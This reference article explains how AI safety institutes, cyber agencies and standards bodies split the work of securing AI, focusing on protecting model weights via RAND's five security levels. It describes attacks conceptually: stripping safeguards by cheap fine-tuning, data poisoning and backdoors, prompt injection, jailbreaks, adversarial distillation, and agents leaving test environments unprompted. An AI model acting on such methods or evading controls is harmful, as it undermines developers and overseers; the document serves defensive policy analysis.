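# How AI safety institutes and cybersecurity agencies divide the work of securing AI, including model weights

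## The two kinds of public body and what they protect

AI safety institutes and cybersecurity agencies are government bodies that both help secure advanced AI. The institutes, the first of which date from late 2023, test AI models to learn what they can do and how they might cause harm. The cybersecurity agencies are older and protect computers and networks of every kind against intruders. Their work overlaps at the companies that build the most capable models, because these companies make technology that may be dangerous and that thieves may want to steal. A model's weights, which are stored as a file of numbers, are among such a company's most valuable possessions, and anyone who copies that file has the model. Governments differ on which public body should help protect the weights.

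### Safety institutes

A safety institute is a government technical body that researches the risks of advanced AI systems and evaluates the systems by setting them tasks and measuring how they perform. Some no longer have "safety" in their names. The UK government's founding paper for its institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), named four areas for early tests: abilities that would help someone carry out an attack, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of a model's safeguards (the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests), and behaviour that could lead to people losing control of the system.

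The founding paper also limited the institute's role. The institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any model as safe, and would take no responsibility for release decisions. Companies would share information with it voluntarily. It would produce knowledge that ministers and developers could act on or ignore.

The institutes still work roughly this way. The British one, now the AI Security Institute, describes itself as a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It tests leading models before and after release and advises policymakers on what it finds. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is a unit of the Commerce Department and tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according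 to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that it can measure a model's abilities and not just its refusals. These versions are similar to what someone who stole the model's weights would use.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) is the best account of the early period. It groups the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" of technical government bodies that dealt only with the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. Their main work was evaluation, which informed research, standards writing, and cooperation with companies and other governments. The British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, and was the only one to have published substantial evaluations. The American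 institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff, and Japan's had announced that it would do no research and development of its own.

Araujo and colleagues thought the lack of formal powers was mostly an advantage, since it kept the institutes small, quick and out of political fights. The institutes still had some leverage, because a company that refused government testing risked legislation. Araujo and colleagues also noted critics' concern that the institutes might duplicate the work of existing standards organisations. The same concern applies to cybersecurity agencies, and it arose early, since the American institute's 2024 draft guidance on the misuse of AI models already included measures against model theft.

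The names have changed since then. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (UK government, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with much the same role, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. By October 2026 CAISI was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

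The UK AI Security Institute took its current name in 2025, with "security" referring to AI risks that threaten the public or the country, such as help with chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Its founding paper of 2023 had used the word differently, defining AI security as the protection of AI systems against attackers, including thieves, and AI safety as the prevention of harms from AI. The institute's name therefore doesn't imply that it protects anyone's servers.

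### Cyber agencies, standards bodies and regulators

A cyber agency is a government body whose general task is to protect computers and networks. Britain's is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The government formed the NCSC in 2016 from parts of GCHQ and the domestic security service, MI5. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) leads the national effort to reduce risk to cyber and physical infrastructure. The National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, also has a defensive role.

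These agencies collect intelligence about attackers, publish guidance on how to keep them out, and help victims when they get in. When an organisation reports an attack, the NCSC grades it by severity and assigns each significant case to a member of its incident team, who works directly with the victim. Often the agency learns of an intrusion first and contacts the victim itself. According to a 2018 NCSC brochure, the agency can use GCHQ's information to work out who the attacker is, what the likely motive is and whether there are other victims. A team of AI researchers in a science ministry has no comparable knowledge of foreign hackers.

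The NCSC is not a regulator either, and it tells victims so. It does not pass details of an incident to regulators without the victim's consent, and freedom of information law does not cover its files. These protections presumably exist because a company that expects to be fined after reporting an incident will delay reporting it. Both the British institute and the British cyber agency depend on companies choosing to deal with them, and both would lose some of that cooperation if they could punish companies.

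Two other kinds of body also help to secure AI. One is the standards body, which describes good practice in enough detail that a company can follow it and someone else can check. The American example is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is also the parent organisation of CAISSI, the American safety institute. The tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* include writing guidelines for the security of AI systems and helping industry to develop voluntary standards. A company that ignores a voluntary standard breaks no law, unless a legislature or a contract has made the standard binding.

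A regulator enforces legal duties and can penalise a company that fails to meet them. The EU AI Office, which began work in 2024, is a regulator that also does much of what a safety institute does. Araujo and colleagues noted that it oversees the whole European AI market and has a unit for AI safety. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law. Its guidance on the country's network security rules shows how a cyber agency and a regulator can work in the same field. Under those rules, the NCSC monitors incidents, issues early warnings and gives technical support to the separate authorities that do the enforcing.

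### Model weights

A modern AI model answers a question by turning it into numbers, combining them with a very large set of stored numbers called weights, and turning the result back into text. The weights start out random, and training gradually adjusts them until the output is useful. RAND, an American research organisation whose 2024 report on the subject has shaped much of the later discussion, defines weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. The surrounding software also matters, but it can't provide those capabilities without the weights.

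The weights are files. Lisa Thiergart co-leads an industry group that wants American AI companies to be able to withstand the most capable state attackers. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) described the files as massive matrices stored mostly in specialised data centres, though some developers still kept copies on researchers' own machines. Customers send questions to the developer's servers and get answers back without ever handling the files, and the developer can monitor that traffic, filter it, or close the account.

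Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model on their own premises, given suitable chips and software, and ask it anything without being monitored. They also avoid the cost of training, which is hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps to itself), according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Because the developer still has its own copy, no missing files would reveal the theft. There is also no way to get the stolen copy back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier edition of the same international report as saying that nobody can recall a model once its weights are available for public download. A stolen copy in a foreign government's data centre would be about as hard to recall.

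Someone who steals a model's weights can also get around its safeguards. Filters that screen questions and answers run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. The refusals trained into the model do travel with the weights, but whoever holds the weights can undo them through further training, called fine-tuning. In experiments collected in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), one team removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model whose weights Meta had released, for under $200 of computing time, and another removed a model's safeguards with roughly a hundred training examples. A third found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken safeguards by accident. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the British institute reported in 2025 that a few dozen examples and minutes of training were enough to remove safeguards.

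Most of this evidence comes from models that their developers had released openly, and Llama 2 is old by now. We can only infer that the same would happen to a stolen frontier model, but the inference seems safe because the method requires little more than the file and the ability to train it. Safeguards can also be removed without theft. One of the teams in the MAIAM survey removed them from a closed model through the fine-tuning service that its developer sold to customers. The developer can shut down such a service, but it cannot cut off a thief's access to a stolen model. Some safeguards may also be sturdier than trained refusals. O'Brien and colleagues, several of whom work at the British institute, filtered dangerous material out of the training data, so the model could provide less of it even after someone tampered with the model. If that approach works for the largest models, a theft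 would do less damage, though the thief would still have the model's other capabilities.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no publicly confirmed case of model weight theft as of December 2025. Thefts could still have gone undetected or unreported, because a careful thief leaves few traces and a victim has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

### What else there is to steal

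Weights are one of several things an intruder might be after, and the others call for different protection. Research insights, such as a better way of training, would help a rival build its own model. Thiergart points out that such an insight may amount to a couple of lines of code, which makes it harder to guard than the weights because an employee can memorize it. The rest of a developer's source code and its hardware designs are closer to the trade secrets of any software company. Thiergart's example of a real loss is a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design. Leaks of user data harm the customers whose conversations are exposed, and privacy regulators already have rules for that.

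An intruder may also want to alter the weights rather than steal them. Thiergart expects the incentive for sabotage to grow as countries come to rely on AI for their own research, and she thinks it would remain even if a rival had caught up and no longer needed to steal. This reference therefore uses "weight security" in its usual sense, to mean protection against both theft and tampering.

### Who should do what

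Suppose a developer has just finished training a model and has not yet released it. A foreign intelligence service wants the weights. It has broken into the network of one of the developer's suppliers and is writing to the developer's engineers, posing as a recruiter.

Someone has to judge how dangerous the model would be in the service's hands, because that determines how much protection is worth paying for. Someone has to harden the network and limit how many people and machines can reach the weights. Someone has to detect the intruder, ideally while he is still inside the supplier's systems. Before any of this, someone should have defined adequate protection. The best-known attempt is RAND's scale of five security levels, which ranks defences by the attackers they can withstand. Someone other than the developer should also check that the protection is in place.

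The developer will do much of this work itself, since it runs the network and employs the staff. But *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on the views of more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, concluded that AI companies face threats from nation states that no company can deal with alone. Its list of the most important measures starts with a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets, followed by better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports. Audits of AI companies and tamper-resistant hardware to hold the weights appear further down. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers and governments, and they disclose that it could profit from several of the recommendations. That is a reason for caution about the call for more audits, but it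 has less bearing on the claim that a private company is outmatched by a foreign intelligence service.

The safety institute seems best placed to rate the model, since it may well have tested it already. The cyber agency seems best placed to spot the intruder, since it may be watching the same foreign intelligence service for other reasons. It is less clear who should help harden the network. Cyber agencies have given advice on network security for years, but a cluster of AI chips that must answer millions of customers while keeping the model's weights secret is unusual, and the people who understand it best may work at the institute or the developer. Either body could write a security standard, as could a standards organisation such as NIST. Neither is well suited to checking compliance, at least in Britain, where both have told companies that they are not regulators.

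The tasks also depend on each other. To set sensible priorities, the cyber agency needs to know which of the developer's models would be dangerous if stolen. The developer's security team can make little use of the institute's rating without some idea of who is trying to break in.

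## Which security problems are specific to AI

Some of the jobs in that example would be the same at any company with a valuable secret, and others exist only because the secret is an AI model. A government that wants to divide them between a safety institute and a cyber agency needs a way to tell them apart. Sorting AI risks by whether anyone intended the harm or by what part the model played in it, as researchers and officials often do, doesn't help much in deciding who should do the work. This reference proposes a third test, which works better but also has gaps.

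### Intent

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. The paper illustrates the difference with errors in sent messages. If noise garbles a message, a checksum (a short number computed from the text) will reveal the error. A checksum does not protect against someone who alters the message on purpose, because that person can compute a new one to match. Protecting against deliberate changes requires a cryptographic code that only someone with a secret key can produce.

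The distinction between safety and security works well for simple cases. A self-driving car may drive safely in ordinary conditions but still be open to remote hacking, and a medical AI may be well protected against data theft but still give biased results.

Misuse is harder to classify as a safety or security problem, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. They count some misuse as a safety failure, such as when a chatbot gives someone wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training, and some as a security failure, such as when someone tricks a chatbot past its filters to get malicious code. But a chatbot might also write malicious code for someone who simply asks. This doesn't look like an accident, since the user meant harm, or like an attack on the system, since the user only asked for the code. Whether the harm was "unintended" depends on whether we mean the user's intentions or the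 developer's.

Filters are similarly hard to classify as either safety or security. Lin and colleagues list them among the tools of AI safety, so building one is safety work, but it becomes a security matter when a user gets around the filter. The same engineers would probably build the filter and deal with users getting around it.

Official bodies also use "safety" and "security" inconsistently. Lin and colleagues point out that the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* treated malicious use as a safety matter. That same year, the British institute put "security" in its name to describe much the same risks.

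The definitions would be a poor guide to who should do what, even if everyone agreed on them. A thief with a stolen password and a user who prompts a model to misbehave both act deliberately, but people who know how to stop one may know little about stopping the other.

### The model's role

A model can be the target of an attack or a tool for carrying one out. It can also cause harm by its own actions, such as leaving its test environment when no one told it to.

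American agencies now use a version of this test. On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train or evaluate AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the agencies distinguish a cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system or its information, from a "control incident", in which the AI system is the source. An incident counts as a control incident only if the agent took significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. If an agent obeys an instruction planted by an attacker, the agencies count the action as instructed, so it does not meet this condition.

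NIST is considering a similar division in its general guidance on incidents, with one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. This would group misuse with malfunction, whereas Lin and colleagues group deliberate misuse with theft. Either grouping is defensible, but the responsibilities of a public body whose mandate covered "misuse" could depend on which one it used.

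Sorting security problems by the model's role is difficult because a model often has more than one. An agent that obeys a planted instruction is first the target of an attack and then a tool for it. The agencies accept that their two kinds of incident can overlap, since an agent acting on its own may break into another company's systems.

"Target" is also a broad category. Someone can attack a model by copying its weights, corrupting its training data or asking it millions of questions, and the defences against these attacks have little in common. The agencies don't seem to have used their definitions to divide the work. CAISSI developed the October practices with the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA, and drew on its experience of testing models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

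### The substitution test

The substitution test is whether a security task would change if the protected file held chip designs instead of model weights. If not, the task is ordinary security, and a cyber agency can help with it as it would at any other company. If so, something about the task is specific to AI. Chip designs make a good comparison because they are also digital, secret and worth a great deal to a foreign government.

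The UK government reasoned in a similar way in its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code for AI developers and the organisations that use their systems. The code treats AI security as a subset of cyber security and supplements an existing code for software. The government thought AI needed its own code because it differs from other software in ways such as its exposure to data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. Its list of differences does not include theft of weights. Where weights could be confidential, the code simply requires developers to put "proportionate protections" in place.

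The substitution test assumes there is a file to protect, so it is awkward to apply when the attacker never touches the file. Its answer can also be a matter of degree. Unlike chip designs, weights have to sit on machines that serve customers all day, which affects the controls that protect them.

Finally, a task can be specific to AI without requiring much knowledge of it. Under the British code, developers should consider limiting how fast customers can query a model, which makes the model harder to reverse-engineer. Chip designs don't need this protection because customers don't query them, but setting a rate limit takes only ordinary web engineering skills.

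### Seven cases

The following cases cover most of what people mean by AI security. Six are attacks and the last is a task for the defenders.

- Stolen passwords: an intruder gets hold of an engineer's password and uses it to copy the weights. The developer's servers respond as they would to the engineer.
- A bribed employee: someone who works with the weights copies them for money. The employee doesn't need to break in, having access already.
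- Poisoned data and backdoors: an attacker slips material into the training data so that the model learns something its developer never intended. With a backdoor, the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears.
- Prompt injection: an attacker puts instructions in a web page or email that a model will read while it works for someone else. The model may then follow them as if they came from its user.
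- Jailbreaks: a user words a request so that the model gives help its safeguards should refuse. The user needs nothing more than an ordinary account.
- Distillation: someone trains a model on another model's answers without permission. The new model gains some of the old one's abilities, though the weights never leave the developer.
- Judging the harm: someone estimates what a thief could do with a stolen model.

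Lin and colleagues also call jailbreaks "prompt injection". Separating the two is useful because the user is the victim of a prompt injection but the attacker in a jailbreak.

| Case | Intent test | Role test | Substitution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen passwords | Security | Target | Same task for chip designs |
| Bribed employee | Security | Target | Same task for chip designs |
| Poisoned data or backdoor | Security | Target, then possibly tool | Partly different: a saboteur could alter a chip design too, but finding a backdoor in a model means testing its behaviour |
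| Prompt injection | Security | Target and tool | Different: a design file doesn't follow instructions |
| Jailbreak | Security, though it defeats a safety measure | Target and tool | Different: a design file doesn't refuse requests |
| Distillation | Security | Target | Unclear: nobody takes the file |
| Judging the harm | No clear answer | Tool, in the thief's hands | Different: the assessor has to measure what the model can do |

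The intent test classifies all six attacks as security problems, so it can't divide them between two bodies that both work on security. The role test doesn't separate them either, because the model is a target in all six. The substitution test does separate the cases, and it clearly classifies the two thefts of weights as ordinary security problems.

Data poisoning is only partly specific to AI. A developer can restrict who can change its training data, as it would with any important file. But a lot of training data comes from the public internet, and Tallam (2025) notes in *Security-First AI* that poisoned material may look innocuous to human reviewers and that a small amount may be enough to create a backdoor. Tallam holds positions at a security company and at Berkeley, and argues that AI developers should put security first, but the British government also expected developers to discover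 poisoned data after training, if at all, at which point someone has to examine the model.

### Distillation

Distillation is the hardest of the seven to classify. It trains one model, called the student, on the answers of another, called the teacher. The technique is common and often legitimate, but adversarial distillation is disputed. It often involves breaking the terms of use set by the teacher's developer, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). How much the student learns depends partly on how many answers its developer can collect and how much computing power the developer has. The student may pick up the teacher's abilities without its safeguards.

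Copying a model by querying it has a similar result to stealing its weights, though the copy is less exact. The copier uses the service as a customer and doesn't have to break into a network or open restricted files. In July 2026 OpenAI detected a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the working that a model produces before it answers. The campaign involved about 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, and people associated with the Chinese company Moonshot AI were at the core of it. OpenAI said that the operators had not compromised any database or broken its encryption, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Conventional security still mattered, because OpenAI had to fix some weaknesses in how its service handled the reasoning.

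The US government treats distillation attacks as a threat to national security. In April 2026, a White House memo accused China of running industrial-scale campaigns to steal AI secrets (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan to fight them would worry Chinese developers much. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory on the practice, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as the government's most detailed public account of the practice so far.

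The agencies write that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) through millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. They also use middlemen known as "transfer stations", which get around regional restrictions and make requests harder to trace.

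The agencies say that all this violates the American companies' terms of use. Lawyers normally handle such violations, but the agencies describe the activity as a cyberattack. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), they map it, from first access to the removal of data, onto MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and refer readers to related guidance from NIST.

Outsiders can't check most of these allegations. Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Some of the advisory's details also look careless. Its list of models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic didn't release until September 2025. The general claim has more support, since OpenAI and Anthropic have each reported large distillation campaigns on their own services, though both companies would benefit from action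 against Chinese competitors.

Cyber agencies deal with a breach of terms of use partly because of what a rival could do with the copied abilities. The agencies warned that better Chinese models could strengthen military and cyberattack capabilities, according to Asianet Newsable's *US agencies warn of China's 'industrial-scale' AI data extraction*. These agencies are also used to tracing people who hide behind middlemen.

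The substitution test is inconclusive here. The closest equivalent for chips is a rival who buys the finished product and works out how it was made. A chip company can't change its product when a rival buys it, but an AI developer can change every answer it gives. Much of the agencies' advice depends on this difference.

The agencies' advice on detection requires little knowledge of AI. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the warning signs, including accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately, and groups of accounts that act together. Most of these would be familiar to a bank's fraud team. The agencies also want developers, cloud companies and other intermediaries to compare what they see, because a campaign spread over many services may look harmless on each one.

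The agencies suggest that developers respond to suspected distillers by subtly altering the answers they give them, for example by limiting the depth of the reasoning or by reaching the right answer in varying ways. Developers can also switch suspects to a weaker model without telling them. To find out whether altered answers make worse training material, someone has to train a student model on them and test it. Someone also has to check that the answers are still good enough for honest customers suspected by mistake. The agencies also mention differential privacy, which here means adding controlled noise to a model's outputs, and acknowledge that it can make the model less accurate. To choose the amount of noise, someone has to measure its effect on both distillation and accuracy.

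OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an experiment on how much cyber ability passes from a teacher model to a student model. OpenAI trained two versions of a single pretrained model on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version was trained with the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other with only what customers normally see, which includes summaries of the reasoning.

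The version with the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). After further training, it did better only when OpenAI allowed it the most computing power in the test. With less, the version that had seen summaries did better. OpenAI still concluded that hiding the reasoning may limit the spread of cyberattack abilities. That seems a fair reading of the result at the highest computing power, but the benefit is smaller and less consistent than one might have guessed. The study was also internal, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping its models' reasoning secret.

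The agencies' advice could also interfere with safety testing. An automated evaluation may look much like distillation because it can send huge numbers of questions without human pauses. If a developer quietly gave a safety institute a weakened model, the institute would underestimate what the real one could do. The agencies recommend that developers tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's behaviour. CAISSI, which runs such evaluations, did not co-author the advisory.

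### A working criterion

Distillation is much easier to deal with when split into separate tasks. Spotting suspicious accounts and tracing them to a company in China is work for cyber agencies and the developers' own security teams. Finding out which abilities a student model can acquire, and which countermeasures prevent it, requires experiments on models. This suggests, as a working criterion, that a task calls for a safety institute when it requires measuring what a model can or will do.

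Security work is specific to AI if it depends on knowing what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software, or what it will do, such as how often an agent obeys instructions planted in an email. Judging the harm from a stolen model and testing how well a model resists jailbreaks both meet this criterion, but vetting employees does not. Dealing with prompt injection involves both AI-specific and general security work. Measuring how often a model obeys injected instructions is specific to AI, but the British code's advice to give an AI system only the permissions it needs is sensible whatever the result.

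Organizations other than safety institutes can also take these measurements. OpenAI ran the distillation experiment itself, and a cyber agency could hire people to do similar work, as the NSA may be doing at its Super Intelligence Security Center. An institute's advantage is that it has no product to sell and may already have tested models from several developers. The criterion also leaves out tasks where knowledge of models is useful but not essential. For instance, someone designing the servers that hold a model's weights may well need to know how the model runs, but not whether it can help build a weapon.

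## What protecting model weights involves, and how much of it is ordinary security

A thief can try to reach a model's weights through the offices, suppliers or employees of the company whose servers hold them. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which introduced the scale of five security levels, is the fullest public account of how to prevent such theft. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They sorted attackers by their resources, listed the ways to steal weights, estimated which attackers could use which methods, and matched defences to each kind of attacker.

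### The attackers

RAND classifies attackers by the resources they commit to a single operation. A skilled hacking group making an opportunistic attempt therefore ranks below the same group pursuing a high-priority target. Each class can do everything the classes below it can do, and each security level shares its number with the class it should withstand.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | People and time | Budget for the operation |
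|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or an employee with access | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100 specialists, for a year | Up to $10 million |
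| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, for years | Up to $1 billion |

SL3 covers both criminal syndicates and disgruntled researchers, who have far less money and skill but don't need to break in. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, although the defences only partly overlap.

The top two classes both consist mainly of states, and they differ in how much priority a state gives the target. RAND estimates that each of the top cyber powers can run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-type ones. At that rate, a leading AI company can hardly count on being overlooked. The budgets may also overstate what attacks cost, because a state that has already built its hacking tools can reuse them at little extra cost.

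### The ways in

RAND (2024) sorts 38 ways to steal model weights, which it calls attack vectors, into nine groups. A security team at a bank or an aircraft maker would recognize eight of the groups. They include exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, finding a badly protected copy of the file, compromising a supplier, tapping a cable, breaking into the building and recruiting an employee.

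Many of these attacks need little skill or money. A USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device cost $180. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. Recruiting an employee is also easier than most people assume, according to RAND, because a spy doesn't have to admit to being one. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast, for example, might help someone who claims to be trying to slow it down.

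The ninth group contains five vectors that RAND calls AI-specific. Two of them, exploiting flaws in machine-learning software and planting malicious code in its supply chain, are ordinary software attacks. In the third, an attacker writes a prompt that causes the system around the model to run the attacker's code. The fourth, model extraction, means working out the weights from the model's answers, and the fifth is distillation. RAND left out data poisoning and most prompt injection because they are less likely to be involved in stealing weights.

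The researchers then asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of operation was to succeed with each attack vector against an average technology company. A defence against a vector generally belongs to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 with that vector. Eight vectors scored above 1 only for the top two classes, so a company that had prepared for criminals might never have considered them.

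These scores are rough summaries of expert opinion. The experts mostly agreed about what weaker attackers could do, but disagreed much more about what states could do. They also agreed that nobody knew much about how feasible the AI-specific vectors were. Public records of past attacks can't resolve these questions, because many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

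RAND's lists of defences are long because strong defences against one group of attack vectors don't make up for weak defences against another. If a forgotten copy of the weights sits on a poorly protected server, an attacker can steal it however well the developer guards the main copy.

### The five levels

SL1 consists of measures most technology companies already take, such as installing updates within a few weeks and asking for a second proof of identity at login. At SL2, the company keeps the weights only on servers, never on laptops, and pays outsiders to try to break in. SL2 doesn't cover threats from insiders, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

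Under SL3, the company assumes that the attacker already has an employee's access. It keeps the weights in a few central places, and even authorised staff can't simply read or copy them. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. The company also needs two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely.

At SL4 the company stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the most important points. It keeps the weights in a physically separate setup, connected to the outside through simple, specialised devices. It has four independent layers of security and a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of whom have dealt with state hackers. It must also review every application on machines that can reach the weights. RAND expects that popular machine-learning software would fail a strict review because it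 depends on so much other code, so the company would have to secure it at great effort or write its own.

SL5 requires eight independent layers of security. The company keeps the weights either on a completely isolated network, from which no more than 50 gigabytes of data may leave each month, or inside tamper-proof devices that can run the model but can't output its weights. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible because some of the equipment didn't exist, and that companies would probably need help from the national security community.

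RAND also defined SL5 more cautiously than the other levels. Systems at the first four levels can "likely" thwart their attackers, but one could only "plausibly" claim this of an SL5 system. The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the measures for SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

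### How much of this is ordinary

By a rough count of the measures listed in RAND's 2024 report, around 98 of the 106 up to SL3 are ordinary security. All 26 measures in SL1 would make sense for a company protecting chip designs. SL2 adds 40, of which two concern the model: training it on known attacks, and adding a secret text to each user's prompt to limit an attacker's control over the answer. SL3 adds another 40, of which about six depend on the protected file being a model. These restrict how staff and software interact with the model, block suspicious queries and limit how fast each account can ask questions.

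A count like this understates the AI-specific share of the effort, because a rule about locking idle screens counts as much as a redesign of how researchers work with the model. But RAND thought several of the AI-specific measures, such as screening for hostile prompts, were less reliable than most of the ordinary ones.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, defines SL3 more exactly by proposing 262 controls against 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls that American federal agencies use for their own systems, so most of them are presumably familiar to security professionals. RAND designed the framework so that a company could put it in place step by step within six to twelve months. That is a planning estimate, and a company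 that has many data centres and usually gives researchers free access might well need longer.

Other attempts to write standards for AI have started from the same catalogue. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an overlay, a set of changes and additions that adapts the NIST controls to a particular use. Its first version has 43 controls and deals mainly with buildings, hardware and staff, because a company that wants to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 has to plan for them years in advance. NIST (2026) is also drafting overlays for AI systems, and assumes that an organisation already has the catalogue's standard controls for systems of moderate importance.

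A cyber agency could advise on most of what a developer has to do to reach SL3 without first learning much about AI. The remaining measures are harder to assign. They exist because the developer has to use the weights constantly while preventing anyone from copying them.

### Using weights without exposing them

Very few people need to see a model's weights. Customers never handle the file that contains them, and most of the developer's researchers can work without reading it.

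RAND therefore recommends, from SL3 upwards, that all access go through restricted interfaces. It describes three kinds:

- Reviewed functions: staff can use only those functions that the security team has checked. A researcher who is fine-tuning the model, for example, can send in data and receive the results of the model's final layer, then send back corrections.
- Limited output: researchers can run any code they like on the weights, but only a small amount of data can leave the machine. RAND gives 400 kilobytes an hour as an example.
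- An isolated room: engineers can work freely with the weights on machines with no outside connection, and guards make sure that no storage devices enter or leave.

Checking the functions takes some knowledge of how models work. A function that returns a single weight can expose all of them if someone calls it a trillion times. Less obviously, an engineer can also recover the weights with a function that runs the model and reports its error, if the engineer can choose any formula for the error. RAND adds that many popular tools for debugging models or studying how they work internally don't fit any of the three kinds, because they give full access to the weights. Safety researchers are among the people who would lose these tools.

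Even with good interfaces, the weights are exposed while the model is running. Encryption protects them on a disk or in transit, but chips normally have to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing addresses this by having the chip decrypt and use the weights inside a sealed area that even the machine's administrator can't read. The experts RAND interviewed agreed overwhelmingly that this was an important next step. RAND's conditions include that the sealed area run only code that reviewers have approved in advance, that this code output nothing except the model's answers, and that the hardware resist physical tampering. The versions available for AI chips in 2024 didn't meet the tampering condition.

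Confidential computing also depends on attestation, in which a chip produces a signed record of its hardware and the code it is running. The developer can check this record before sending the weights to that chip. Attestation is an established technique, but a large model runs on many chips at once, and each must pass the check without slowing the service much.

These chips pass data to each other over very fast links, which also need protection because an intruder on one might be able to collect parts of the model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends that data centres start with NIST's controls for high-impact systems, then work out where the links between AI chips, and the networks used to manage the machines, need different controls. Spotting a theft on a link between chips requires knowing what normal traffic on it looks like.

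This work mainly requires knowing how a model runs, and chip makers, cloud companies and developers have that knowledge. It rarely involves measuring what the model can do, so by the working criterion from the previous section, it isn't obviously a task for a safety institute.

### An example: capping the outgoing data

Limiting outgoing data draws on both kinds of knowledge. Suppose a model has 1 trillion weights of one byte each. The file is then 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A thief can copy it in about 2.2 hours over a connection of 1 gigabit (1 billion bits) per second. If the developer caps the connection at 1 megabit (1 million bits) per second, the theft takes about 93 days.

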